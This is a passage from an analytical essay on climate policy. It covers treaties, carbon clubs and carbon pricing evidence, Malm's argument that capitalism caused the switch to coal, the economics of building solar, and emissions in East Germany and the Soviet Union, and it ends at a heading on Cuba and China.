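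The outlook has improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since. It is hard to say how much of this the agreement achieved. In a summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP credits climate policies with real effects but also notes that solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

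The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj adds that countries on track to meet their pledges typically set weak ones, in some cases weaker than what their current trends would achieve (Rogelj, 2026). Nearly every country joined a treaty that required little of it, which is roughly what Barrett's theory would predict.

The annual UN climate conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It ended two days late and, for the first time since 2009, without an overall political agreement. According to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the EU and many small island states, then refused to adopt a text that did not mention fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*,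 blame the EU instead, and say many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

Governments at the conference still settled 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries also signed a pledge to get 35 percent of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035.

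Saudi Arabia was defending the value of its oil rather than free-riding, as it was in its dispute with the IPCC. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a small group of countries can block a decision that every other country supports.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A *climate club* is a group of countries that agree to cut emissions and impose trade penalties on non-members. It would not need Saudi Arabia's consent. In Nordhaus's version, each member charges at least an agreed price for carbon, through a tax or tradable permits, and puts a tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members.

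He began with what countries would do alone. A country that cares only about its own losses sets a carbon price of *τ = θγ*, where *γ* is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide and *θ* is the country's share of the world economy, which he assumes is also its share of the damage. If a tonne does $25 of damage, a country with a tenth of the world economy will charge $2.50. The world's average price is the best price, *γ*, multiplied by the sum of the squared shares. This sum is 10 percent with ten equal countries and about 12 percent with countries' real sizes.

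Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tried four carbon prices and eleven tariffs, from 0 to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a coalition that no region or group of regions would benefit from joining or leaving. No region joined at any carbon price when the tariff was zero, but with a tariff the results depended on the carbon price.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if all regions join | Result with a tariff |
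|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All join at low tariffs |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at a 5% tariff |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at a 10% tariff |

His American example shows why a tariff has so much effect. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of that $35.5 billion comes from the tariffs it would charge countries still outside, not from climate benefits, so it would disappear if they joined too.

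The club fails at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises much faster than the price. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions grows with the square of the cut, so raising the carbon price from $25 to $100 makes that cost sixteen times as large, while the tariff rate on non-members stays the same. Most countries would rather pay the tariff than join. With few members, the club's tariff hurts outsiders less, and at medium tariffs a $100 target leads to a lower average world carbon price than a $50 target.

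This is a serious weakness, since the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. Cheaper clean technology would help by lowering the cost of joining.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that governments would rewrite trade law to permit the penalties. He warned that the proposal could endanger open trade and offered it more as an illustration than as a plan. The G7 countries founded a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalties.

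### The European border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest existing policy to a club penalty. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them, at the price of a European permit. If making a tonne of steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €75 per tonne, the full charge would be €150, minus any carbon price the producer had already paid at home. The charge took effect in January 2026, and the EU is raising it in steps until 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own factories.

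A club tariff would apply to everything a non-member exports to members, and would end when its government joined. The European charge applies to only a few goods, and a clean foreign factory pays little even if its government has no climate policy. Nordhaus concluded that charges of this kind, which he called carbon duties, would attract few members, because most emissions don't come from making traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, for example, so a border charge hardly affects its coal plants.

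The European charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, since they then keep money the EU would otherwise collect. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) reports that all large middle-income economies now have a carbon price or are planning one, with the biggest recent steps in India and Viet Nam. The charge probably had some influence, though China was already running trial schemes in 2013. The charge also causes resentment. According to Chatterjee and Kung, many developing countries objected at Antalya to the harm from such "unilateral trade measures".

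### What carbon prices have done

The World Bank counted 87 carbon taxes and permit schemes in 2026. They cover just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. The French research institute I4CE, in *Global carbon accounts 2025* (2025), put the share at 6 percent after removing exemptions, tax reductions and free permits. That figure understates the incentive to cut emissions, because a factory with free permits can sell any it doesn't need.

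*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon pricing schemes. Each study compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the carbon price. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4 percent. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the average to 6.8 percent.

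Schemes with higher carbon prices did not reliably cut emissions more. China's trial schemes, where permits cost less than $8, cut emissions by about 13 percent, compared with about 7 percent in the EU at $20. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that cuts were cheaper in China, and that companies took even a low price as a sign that the government was serious. They still expect that raising the price within a scheme would cut emissions more. But very few studies cover prices above $30, and more than 50 schemes have no evaluation.

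Jessica Green was more pessimistic in her 2021 review of 37 studies, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?*, which put the usual reduction at 0 to 2 percent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues present their result as much larger than hers, though they say they can't compare the two formally. The gap may be smaller than it looks because Green gave a yearly rate, while they measured the total difference from what emissions would have been without a carbon price. Cuts of 1 percent a year add up to about 7 percent after seven years.

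Carbon prices have had a small effect on world emissions so far. If we roughly assume that each pricing scheme cut the emissions it covers by 7 to 10 percent, world emissions would be 2 to 3 percent lower than without the schemes. That is about three or four years of growth at the recent rate.

### Green's objection

In *It's Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters*, Green also objects that "managing tons" through carbon prices, offsets and net-zero targets is too technical for the public to follow, which lets owners of fossil assets bend the rules in their favour. She would reduce those owners' power directly, for example by having governments withdraw from the arrangement in many investment treaties that lets foreign companies sue over policies that reduce their profits. Fossil fuel companies have been involved in about a fifth of these cases since 2013, with an average award of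 $600 million.

The free permits that European industry received for two decades support her account. So does Canada's decision to drop its fuel charge in April 2025. According to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, that decision was the main reason global carbon tax revenue fell by 20 percent that year.

Defenders of carbon pricing can reply that a high enough price does affect the owners, because it makes a coal plant worth less. Britain put an extra charge on carbon from power stations in 2013. Marion Leroutier (2022) estimated that, up to 2017, the sector's annual emissions were on average 20 to 26 percent lower than they would have been without the charge. The last coal plant closed in 2024. But Britain had few coal miners left to object, so the price may have succeeded because the industry had already lost its political power.

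Green's own remedies also face the problem of free-riding. She praises the agreement among more than 145 countries and jurisdictions on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, which would leave fossil fuel companies less money for lobbying. If one country taxes a company's profits at less than that, others can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by staying out. This penalizes outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. But the United States was a powerful outsider, and in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules.

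Subsidies that create owners of green assets have also had mixed success. American tax credits raised electric car sales, and Green notes that carmakers and their largest union lobbied to keep the credits. Congress repealed them anyway in 2025, a few months after Canada dropped its fuel charge.

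## Is capitalism the cause of climate change?

Treaties and carbon prices can make pollution more expensive, but they leave most factories, mines and power plants with owners who run them for profit. Anti-capitalists argue that this is why such measures achieve too little. Andreas Malm, a Swedish human ecologist, has made the best-known historical case for this view, based on British cotton mills, whose owners switched from water wheels to coal-fired steam engines between about 1825 and 1850.

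### Why mill owners switched to coal

People in Britain had burned coal for heat since Roman times. But a household needs only so much heat, so this use could grow little faster than the population. A mill owner who burns coal to make cloth, however, can sell the cloth, buy more machines and burn more coal. In *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, Malm (2013) argues that this is how growth came to depend on fossil fuels. He uses the term *fossil economy* for an economy whose growth depends on burning more and more fossil fuels, and *fossil capital* for capital that expands by burning them.

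In 1784, James Watt patented a steam engine that could drive factory machinery, but most mill owners did without one for decades. In 1800, British cotton mills had 84 of his firm's engines and about a thousand water wheels. Steam didn't catch up with water power until some time between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s.

Malm argues that the mills had not run short of water power, though many historians have supposed they had. He cites Robert Gordon's estimate that in 1838 mills used only 3.4 percent of the potential power of the Irwell, the river that runs through Manchester, and at most 7.2 percent on any of the eleven rivers Gordon studied. The largest water-powered mills had 300 to 500 horsepower, at a time when 60 was a lot for a steam engine. Water was also cheaper, costing £59 per horsepower in 1840 against £86 for steam, according to an estimate by the historian Stanley Chapman. Owners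 had to keep buying coal for steam engines but paid only rent to use a river.

Malm's explanation is that steam gave owners more power over their workers, first by letting them choose where to build. The best sites for water power were in the countryside, where few people lived and even fewer wanted factory work. Owners there had to bring in workers and build them a village, while owners in towns could hire people who had grown up around factories. The engineer Robert Thom offered mill sites with water power at Greenock, near Glasgow, and seven years later about thirty of them still had no tenant. Steam power in Glasgow cost nearly seven times as much, but Glasgow had what Thom called "a trained population".

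Strikes increased this advantage. After Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824, the cotton spinners became the most militant workers in the country. One Manchester firm boasted that it hired new people if its workers did not appear by eight or nine on a Monday morning. The Ashworth brothers, who ran water mills near Bolton, dismissed their strike leaders in 1830 and then struggled to find replacements. The strike wiped out their profits.

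Steam also gave owners control over working hours. When a river ran low or flooded, mill owners sent workers home and made them catch up later, sometimes by adding two hours to a twelve-hour day. The Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and teenagers, and let water mills add only half an hour a day to make up lost time. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 was stricter. A steam engine could run at any hour, and its owner could speed it up to get more cloth out of a shorter day. Laws that protected workers therefore also hastened the switch to coal, which complicates any account that blames the owners alone.

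### From cotton mills to a theory of capitalism

Malm generalises from the mills with a formula that he adapts from Karl Marx:

*M → C (labour + means of production, including F) → production → C′ → M′*

An owner starts with money, *M*, and uses it to buy commodities, *C*, which include labour and means of production such as machines and raw materials. The workers turn these into new goods, *C′*, which the owner sells for a larger sum, *M′*. The aim is always to end up with more money, and the owner reinvests some of the gain in a larger round. Malm adds fossil fuel, *F*, to Marx's list of things the owner must buy. If each round is 3 percent larger than the last and needs the same amount of fuel per unit of output, the owner burns about a third more fuel per round after ten rounds.

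The formula explains why emissions grow once *F* is coal, but it doesn't show that *F* has to be coal. The first generations of cotton manufacturers went through the same cycle of investment and profit with water wheels, and by Malm's own account they grew very rich.

Malm thinks capitalists eventually needed a source of power they could use anywhere and at any time. Rivers could not provide that in 1840. As he notes, electric transmission was still far in the future, so mills had to stand beside the water. Power lines now carry electricity from distant dams and wind farms into cities, and batteries can store some of it for the evening. The pressures he describes could therefore have led owners to coal in the nineteenth century without tying them to it today.

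### The evidence on water power

The main challenge to Malm's history concerns waterpower around Manchester. In *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"*, Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024) estimated the power available in British rivers from detailed terrain data, historical climate records and a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites. They confirmed that most of the country had plenty of waterpower. In 1838, textile mills used less than 2 percent of the available power in most counties and no more than 14 percent in any county.

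For the Irwell, by contrast, Jonell and colleagues put average use of water power at 40 percent, more than ten times Gordon's figure. The gap is partly because they left out high moorland, where people almost never built mills. On some tributaries, use was between 41 and 153 percent. A figure above 100 percent means the mills had more wheels than the river could have driven at once. They point out that adding water power becomes much more expensive once use in a river basin passes roughly 24 percent.

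Water scarcity probably did push mill owners around Manchester towards steam. Jonell and colleagues say owners didn't move to less crowded rivers because they needed the workers, skilled craftsmen and markets they already had there, which is close to Malm's own explanation. Outside this region, they say, something other than scarcity must explain the switch.

The price difference also narrowed. According to the conference abstract *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, the leading early engines cost about £24 to £25 a year per horsepower to run, while efficient compound engines cost a little under £15 by the 1840s. Water was still the cheapest source, but by a trivial amount. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *Comparative Costs and the Diffusion of Steam and Water Power, 1800–1870*, also stresses engines' fuel consumption and the price of coal. This helps explain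 why steam spread so far later in the century, but it explains less well why owners chose steam in the 1820s and 1830s.

Not all owners abandoned the rivers. Hinrichs (2026), in *Leapfrogging or Path Dependence?*, traced more than 1,200 Scottish water mills from maps of 1747–1755 and found that parishes with more of them later had more steam engines too. Owners already had dams and buildings there, and often bought an engine to keep working when the water ran low. Workers had also moved to these parishes, so an owner could install steam without leaving the river to find labour. Each extra mill in 1755 had added about 8 percent to a parish's population growth by 1891.

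In the United States, the scarcity of water power seems to have mattered more. NBER's *Gaining Steam* finds that counties with less water power adopted steam faster, while owners of existing water mills were slow to change because switching was expensive. In Britain, Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, found from a census of engines in rural Suffolk that steam was far more common than historians had thought, and that water and wind could not always replace it, even for businesses that needed little power.

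Malm has good evidence that control of labour was one of the owners' motives, because they and their advisers said so at the time. But he overstated how much water the owners had in the most important place.

An economist could accept all this and still say that owners chose the cheaper option, once the wheel's cost includes recruiting workers and surviving strikes. Malm expected this objection and replied that those costs still need explaining, because they came from the relation between owners and workers. A strike that costs the owner money can win the strikers higher wages. If the workers had owned the mills, they would not have paid extra for an engine that made them easier to replace, though they might still have liked living in a town.

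### Blaming the species

The *Anthropocene* is a proposed geological epoch in which humanity transforms the whole planet. Geologists voted in 2024 against formally adopting the term, but it is still widely used. Some scientists who write about it trace climate change back to our ancestors' mastery of fire. Malm and the human ecologist Alf Hornborg objected in *The geology of mankind?* (2014) that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going.

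Their best argument is about timing. People used fire for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone ran a factory on coal, so the ability to use fire can't explain why British owners began running factories on coal when they did. Malm (2015), in *The Anthropocene Myth*, compared explaining it that way to saying that he dances salsa today because he learned to walk at the age of one. He added that people in northern India knew how to dig and burn coal but had little interest in it. British colonists, who wanted it for their steamboats, had to force farmers into the mines.

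He also pointed out that the 19 million people of New York State used more energy than 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa. Blaming "humanity" for climate change treats a herder in the Sahel and the owner of a private jet as equally responsible.

The philosopher John Gray took the opposite view, that the crisis is a clash between humankind's growing demands and a finite world. The writer Paul Kingsnorth insisted that "we are all implicated". Kingsnorth is partly right, since hundreds of millions of ordinary people drive cars and heat their homes with gas, and many vote against higher fuel taxes. Malm answers that these people had little say in whether governments built motorways or coal plants.

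Malm's argument about timing also creates a difficulty for him, because capitalism existed in Britain long before the 1830s and so can't explain the date by itself either. He also needs the strikes, the factory laws and the fall in profits after 1825. He concedes that the Soviet Union polluted at least as much as its rivals, but sets it aside because it no longer exists.

### How much would have to change?

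People who blame capitalism disagree about which part of it is at fault. The Canadian journalist Naomi Klein, in *This Changes Everything* (2014), mainly blames deregulated markets. Scientists' warnings reached the public in the late 1980s, just as governments were selling public companies, loosening regulations and signing trade agreements that restricted their policies. Ontario, for example, promised good prices for solar power if developers used locally made equipment. Japan and the European Union complained, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the local-equipment requirement in 2013.

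Klein wrote that the necessary measures are "extremely threatening to an elite minority" with a hold on the economy, politics and the media. She would tax and regulate that minority, spend much more public money and rewrite trade rules. A country could do most of this and remain capitalist, although her book's subtitle is *Capitalism vs. the Climate*.

In *Climate Change as Class War* (2022), the geographer Matt Huber focuses less on regulation than on ownership. He holds the people who own and control industrial production responsible for its emissions, rather than consumers. He criticises climate activists, most of whom he places in the professional class, for talking about carbon footprints and asking people to make do with less. A majority of workers might instead support cheap, publicly owned clean electricity, and Huber hopes that unions in the electricity industry could use their ability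 to strike to help win it. But some of those workers have jobs in gas plants and coal mines. Their skills are what Colgan and colleagues call climate-forcing assets, and they may side with their employers.

Jason Moore goes much further in *Capitalism in the Web of Life* (2015), arguing that capitalism has always depended on "cheap nature", meaning food, energy, raw materials and labour that businesses get for less than it costs to replace them. He traces this dependence to European conquest and trade from the fifteenth century, long before steam power. On this account, replacing coal with solar panels would leave much of the problem unsolved, because companies would keep looking for cheap land, minerals and workers.

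An essay in Viewpoint Magazine similarly criticizes Malm for devoting hundreds of pages to how British mills got their power while hardly mentioning the slaves who grew their cotton. This is a fair criticism of his history, but Moore's broader explanation is harder to test because it covers nearly everything that has happened to nature in five hundred years.

Many official scenarios let warming pass 1.5°C and bring it back down later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. In *Overshoot* (2024), Malm and Wim Carton argue that this is a way to protect investments. A company that opens a gas field today needs to sell gas for decades to recover its investment, and the promise of later removal makes those sales seem acceptable. Malm and Carton would close fossil fuel operations early and make the owners take the loss. Their explanation overlaps with asset revaluation, though Colgan and colleagues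 are more open to compensating the owners. A simpler explanation for overshoot is that governments delayed so long that modellers could find few other ways to reach the target.

### A cheap solar farm that nobody builds

The economic geographer Brett Christophers makes the claim that is easiest to test. In *The Price Is Wrong* (2024), he argues that people focus too much on the falling cost of wind and solar power. Companies build what they expect to be profitable, and power that is cheap to generate can still earn them too little.

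Suppose a solar farm can produce power for $40 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant for $70, including the return investors require. At first, gas plants set the market price at $70 all day, and solar developers make a lot of money. They build so many farms that the midday price falls to $10. A new farm would now sell 60 percent of its power at $10 and 40 percent at $70, for an average of $34. It needs $40, so nobody builds it, even though it could produce power for much less than a gas plant.

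More power at midday is worth very little, as an economist might point out, but the other 40 percent of the new farm's power would still replace gas, and the market price leaves out the damage that gas does to the climate. A carbon price that added $20 to the cost of gas power would raise the farm's average to $42, enough to get it built. But after a few more farms, the average would fall below $40 again. Batteries would help by moving power from midday to the evening. A government could also guarantee every farm $40, or build the farms itself, which is what Christophers favours.

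In 2023, for example, the British government offered offshore wind developers a guaranteed price of up to £44 per megawatt-hour (in 2012 prices), and nobody bid. The next year it raised the limit to £73, and several developers won contracts.

Christophers adds that companies can earn more elsewhere. He reports typical returns of about 5 to 8 percent on wind and solar projects, while oil companies have expected 15 percent or more from oil and gas. This gap helps explain why oil companies have built so little solar. Solar may still be a good investment, since oil projects are riskier and a pension fund may be happy with a steady 6 percent.

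### Does the growth of solar refute the theory?

The world added about 600 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, compared with less than 20 in 2010. Private companies made most of the panels, and competition between them helped cut prices by about 90%. This is strong evidence against the idea that capitalism can only run on fossil fuels. The cultural theorist Imre Szeman thinks a "solar capitalism" could emerge (cited in Cherniavsky, 2023, *Introducing a Forum on Fossil Capital*).

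Christophers can reply that governments created much of this market. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, and the Chinese government supported its manufacturers generously. Developers in China also showed how much they care about guarantees when the country stopped offering fixed prices to new solar projects on 1 June 2025. They connected about 93 gigawatts in May, rushing to meet the deadline, and only about 14 in June.

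Pakistan is a better case for the optimists. It imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly for households, farms and factories that wanted an alternative to the grid's expensive, unreliable power. These buyers use much of the power themselves, so they gain whenever a panel costs less than the electricity it replaces. Christophers's argument applies less to them than to companies that sell power.

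Fast growth in solar power also doesn't guarantee that people burn less coal. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, whose book is the subject of Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026), argues that coal increased the demand for wood more than it reduced it, because mines needed timber frames and railways needed wooden track. Solar panels could similarly add to the energy people use without replacing much of what they use now. World emissions are still rising, though more slowly than before, so both the optimists and Malm can claim some support so far.

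### Is competition itself a collective action problem?

Malm's history includes a collective action problem. His doctoral thesis, *Fossil Capital* (2014), describes plans for large shared reservoirs that would have given mills a steadier supply of water. The mill owners would have had to share the cost and agree on when to release the water, and they failed to unite behind the plans. Any of them could buy coal without asking the others. One of the plans was for the Irwell, and if Jonell and colleagues are right about how little power that river had left, the failure to cooperate there mattered a great deal.

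Competition can also stop companies from doing something they would all accept. Suppose ten firms sell steel at $500 a tonne, and clean steel costs $50 more to make. A firm that switches alone must charge $550 and loses its customers. If all ten have to switch, they can all charge $550 and keep most of their business. So each firm might refuse to switch alone but support a law that makes them all switch.

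Marx described a case like this in *Capital* (1867). In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, asked Parliament to restrict child labour because competition prevented them from doing it voluntarily. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the next year. The owners kept their firms and still made a profit, so in this case a common rule was enough. A rule on clean steel would be harder to make because it would have to cover foreign competitors too, and governments would face the free-riding problem again.

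Competition can also help the climate. Several of the largest Chinese solar manufacturers lost money in 2024 because they had all built too many factories and kept undercutting one another. They would have been better off agreeing to make fewer panels, but because they kept competing, buyers around the world got cheap clean power.

So the two diagnoses partly describe the same problem. When an anti-capitalist says that rivals would ruin any company that acted responsibly, an economist can call this a collective action problem and propose a rule for all the companies.

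But other parts of Malm's account have nothing to do with competition. If one company had owned every cotton mill in Lancashire, it could have built the reservoirs without negotiating with anyone, but it would still have wanted to replace strikers quickly. Similarly, a company that owned all the world's oil would have no rivals, but it would still lose a fortune by leaving the oil in the ground. Better coordination among owners wouldn't settle a conflict between the owners and everyone else. Someone would have to regulate the owners, buy them out or take their property, and they would have good reason to resist.

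## Did socialist states do less damage?

The Soviet Union and its allies ran industrial economies for decades with very few private owners of factories or mines. Officials decided what each factory should make, and the state kept any surplus. If abolishing private profit is enough to prevent heavy emissions, these countries should not have had them.

Their record can't settle whether the world must abolish capitalism to stop climate change, because a dirty planned economy doesn't prove that a capitalist one can become clean. It also can't show whether capitalism always leads to heavy emissions. Capitalist countries already differed a lot. In 1985, emissions of carbon dioxide per person were 18.9 tonnes in the United States, 9.6 in Britain and 6.2 in France, according to Orfanidis and Sonnabend (2026), in *Did reunification affect CO2 emissions in West Germany?*

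The Soviet Union emitted about 12.5 tonnes per person in 1990, between the British and American figures, but its citizens got less in return. They used about as much energy per person as Western Europeans, whose incomes were two to three times as high. *The efficiency of energy use in the USSR* (Cooper and Schipper, 1992) found that the country made more steel and cement per person than most Western countries, while its people had smaller homes, fewer appliances and far fewer cars.

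### East and West Germany

East and West Germany offer the closest comparison, because they were one country until 1945. The carbon dioxide figures below come from *Szenario zur Entwicklung der CO2-Emissionen in den neuen Bundesländern* (1991) and the sulphur and nitrogen figures from *Luftverunreinigung in der DDR* (1985), both by DIW, an economic research institute in Berlin.

| | East Germany | West Germany |
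|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide per person, late 1980s | over 20 tonnes | 11.5 tonnes |
| Sulphur dioxide per person, 1982 | about 280 kg | about 50 kg |
| Nitrogen oxides per person, 1982 | about 26 kg | about 50 kg |
| Energy per unit of output, 1990 (West = 1) | 2.8 | 1 |

Most of the gap in carbon dioxide came from lignite, a soft brown coal that was East Germany's only abundant fuel. In 1990, East Germans used 12 percent more energy per person than West Germans, and each unit of that energy released 51 percent more carbon dioxide, so they emitted about 70 percent more per person. The East German government had increased lignite mining from 1981 mainly to save on imports. A capitalist East Germany would have had the same lignite, but it might have found it easier to pay for imported oil and gas.

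Lignite doesn't explain why East Germany needed almost three times as much energy per unit of output as West Germany. Economists can't compare the two countries' output precisely, because East German prices were a poor guide to what goods were worth, but the gap is too large for measurement error alone to explain.

East Germany's Boxberg power station alone emitted about 15 percent as much sulphur dioxide as the whole of West Germany. The air around Leipzig and Bitterfeld held about four times as much sulphur dioxide as the air in the Ruhr, West Germany's industrial heartland, according to *30 years of unified Germany*, a publication of the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). East Germany did better on nitrogen oxides because it had fewer cars, moved most freight by rail and burned lignite at fairly low temperatures.

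State ownership should in theory have helped to cut sulphur emissions. A private power company ignores the damage its smoke does to other people's forests and lungs, but the East German state owned the power stations and also paid for the hospitals. Officials nevertheless said they would concentrate on economical ways of removing sulphur. DIW objected that this made little sense, because the benefit of removing sulphur is the damage avoided, which never appears in a power station's accounts. In 1985 East Germany had only a pilot plant for removing sulphur at power stations. In 1983, after public alarm over dying forests, West Germany had ordered large power stations to clean their smoke, and it cut its sulphur emissions by about two thirds by the end of the decade.

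That difference may be due as much to democracy as to ownership. East Germany's 1968 constitution promised clean air and water, and the country passed environmental laws early. By the mid-1970s, according to *Environmental Policy and the Environmental Movement in East Germany*, the government had shifted its attention to consumer goods and welfare. In 1982 it made environmental data secret. Newspapers could not report on the pollution, and residents could not sue a power station. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of planning from those of dictatorship.

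### Why planned economies wasted energy

Planners set output targets, often in tonnes, and managers earned bonuses for meeting them. Managers of steel mills with targets in tonnes had no reason to make lighter steel. Czechoslovakia produced about a tonne of steel per inhabitant each year. A Czech minister later remarked that everyone could keep a tonne of steel under the bed, but nobody could eat it or drive it. Rich capitalist countries produced, on average, less than half as much per inhabitant.

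Energy was also very cheap, and managers often didn't have to cover their costs. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the latter a *soft budget constraint*. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can expect the state to cover its losses with subsidies, easy loans or tax relief. Under a hard budget constraint, it must pay its bills from its own income or close.

Suppose a new boiler costs $100,000 and saves $40,000 worth of fuel a year at world prices. A private owner gets the money back in two and a half years. If the state sells fuel at a quarter of the world price, the boiler saves only $10,000 a year and takes ten years to pay for itself. If a ministry also covers the factory's losses, the manager gains almost nothing from saving fuel. Installing the boiler might even stop production for a few weeks and cost him his bonus.

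Neither a higher fuel price nor a carbon price would change this manager's mind, since the ministry would pay the higher bill too. Capitalist governments also rescue banks and carmakers, but in planned economies such rescues were routine. Evidence from after 1990 fits this account. *The energy intensity of transition countries* (2004) found that energy prices and enterprise restructuring did most to improve energy efficiency in the former planned economies, though it doesn't measure soft budgets directly.

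Output targets also damaged the Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the world's fourth-largest lake. From the 1960s, Soviet planners took so much water from its two rivers to grow cotton that the sea had lost nearly half its area by 1990. The fishery collapsed, and wind spread salt and pesticides from the dry seabed. Planners had expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth more. No private owner profited. But the historian Bruno, in *A New Environmental History of Socialist States*, notes that Soviet irrigation there built on the legacy of the Russian Empire, and the governments that took over in 1991 kept diverting the water.

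### Emissions after 1990

East Germany's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 44 percent between 1990 and 1995. At first they fell because factories closed. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) estimated that emissions in 1991 were about a third lower than in 1987 and attributed the whole drop to the economic collapse. Emissions per unit of output had probably risen slightly.

But between 1991 and 1995, output grew by about a third while emissions fell by another quarter. Gas and oil replaced much of the lignite, and companies modernised or closed old plants. This was expensive. Public transfers from the West reached 140 billion marks in 1995. Easterners also bought many goods made in western Germany or abroad, so some emissions moved elsewhere along with production.

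By 1995, emissions per person were 11.1 tonnes in eastern Germany and 10.9 in the west. Joining a capitalist economy had reduced the east's emissions to about the west's level, which was still well over twice the world average.

Russia had no such help. Its emissions fell by about 40 percent between 1990 and 1998, roughly in line with its output, and millions of people became poor. Over the next decade the economy nearly doubled while emissions rose by about a tenth, which suggests that the Soviet economy had wasted a lot of fuel.

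### The replies

Malm answered the Soviet objection most fully in *Who Lit This Fire?* (2016). He didn't defend the Soviet record. The Soviet Union led the world in coal production at one point in the 1970s, and it had long used forced labour to mine coal, including at the Vorkuta camps in the Arctic. Soviet leaders cared more about total output and their own security than about profit, so he suggested the separate name "fossil Stalinism" for an economy that burns fossil fuels to maximise the power of the bureaucracy.

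But he argued that this was no reason to stop blaming capitalism. Scholars study how capitalism causes poverty even though the Soviet Union had poverty too. He thought the case was stronger for climate, because poverty existed long before capitalism, whereas capitalists created the fossil economy and spread it elsewhere. The Soviet Union also no longer exists, while private companies continue to drill for oil and resist climate policy.

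These are good reasons to study capitalism, and the Soviet record doesn't refute his claim about origins. Soviet planners adopted technology that capitalists had developed, and nobody knows whether a planned economy would have turned to coal first. But under fossil Stalinism, a fossil economy ran without private profit. Even though the Soviet Union collapsed, anyone who wants to replace capitalism still has to explain what would stop the new managers from pursuing output or power in the same way.

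Malm added that such states probably caused only a fraction of all emissions to date. InfluenceMap's *Former Soviet Union (1900-1991)* traces 135 billion tonnes to fuel the country produced, about a sixth of the roughly 833 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world had emitted by 1991. That figure overstates the Soviet Union's own emissions because it includes exported fuel and other greenhouse gases. The world total has nearly doubled since then, so the Soviet share has roughly halved. Malm is right that the share is small and shrinking, which matters for deciding who should pay. But it doesn't show that central planning was clean, because around 1990 the Soviet Union had about 5 percent of the world's people and released about 15 percent of the world's carbon dioxide.

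The geographer Engel-Di Mauro, in *Alternatives to Green Capitalism*, goes further and argues that state socialism did more environmental good than harm. According to Bruno, Engel-Di Mauro finds that socialist countries' share of carbon dioxide emissions between 1946 and 1991 was smaller than their share of world population, although they did badly on sulphur. The result depends on which countries he counts. Nearly half of his 26 socialist states never industrialised, and they include China until 1978, which had about a fifth of the world's people. Their low emissions probably reflect poverty more than planning. He could fairly reply that East Germany is unrepresentative too. Bruno accepts much of his case but objects that doing less damage is not the same as improving the environment.

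Defenders of the socialist states also blame rivalry with the West. Soviet leaders expected to be invaded, and later ran an arms race against richer opponents. East Germany's leaders had to satisfy people who could see how West Germans lived. These pressures were real, but they came from competition between states, which is closer to a collective action problem than to the pursuit of private profit. They also don't explain everything. Bruno points out that many Soviet leaders opposed the rush to industrialise in the late 1920s, so outside hostility did not make it inevitable. Foster (2015) acknowledges in *Late Soviet Ecology and the Planetary Crisis* that Stalin's government went on to purge many of the country's leading ecological thinkers.

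Some socialists reply that these countries were never socialist, because workers did not control the factories and the state behaved like one enormous capitalist. If they are right, no industrial country has tried socialism, so it has no environmental record to judge. This position is consistent, but it weakens the case against private profit. If an economy can be capitalist without private owners, the damage must come from endless accumulation by whoever is in charge, and public ownership won't end that. Engel-Di Mauro rejects this reply because generations of revolutionaries in these countries tried to build something better than capitalism, and he thinks their efforts should count.

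### Cuba and China

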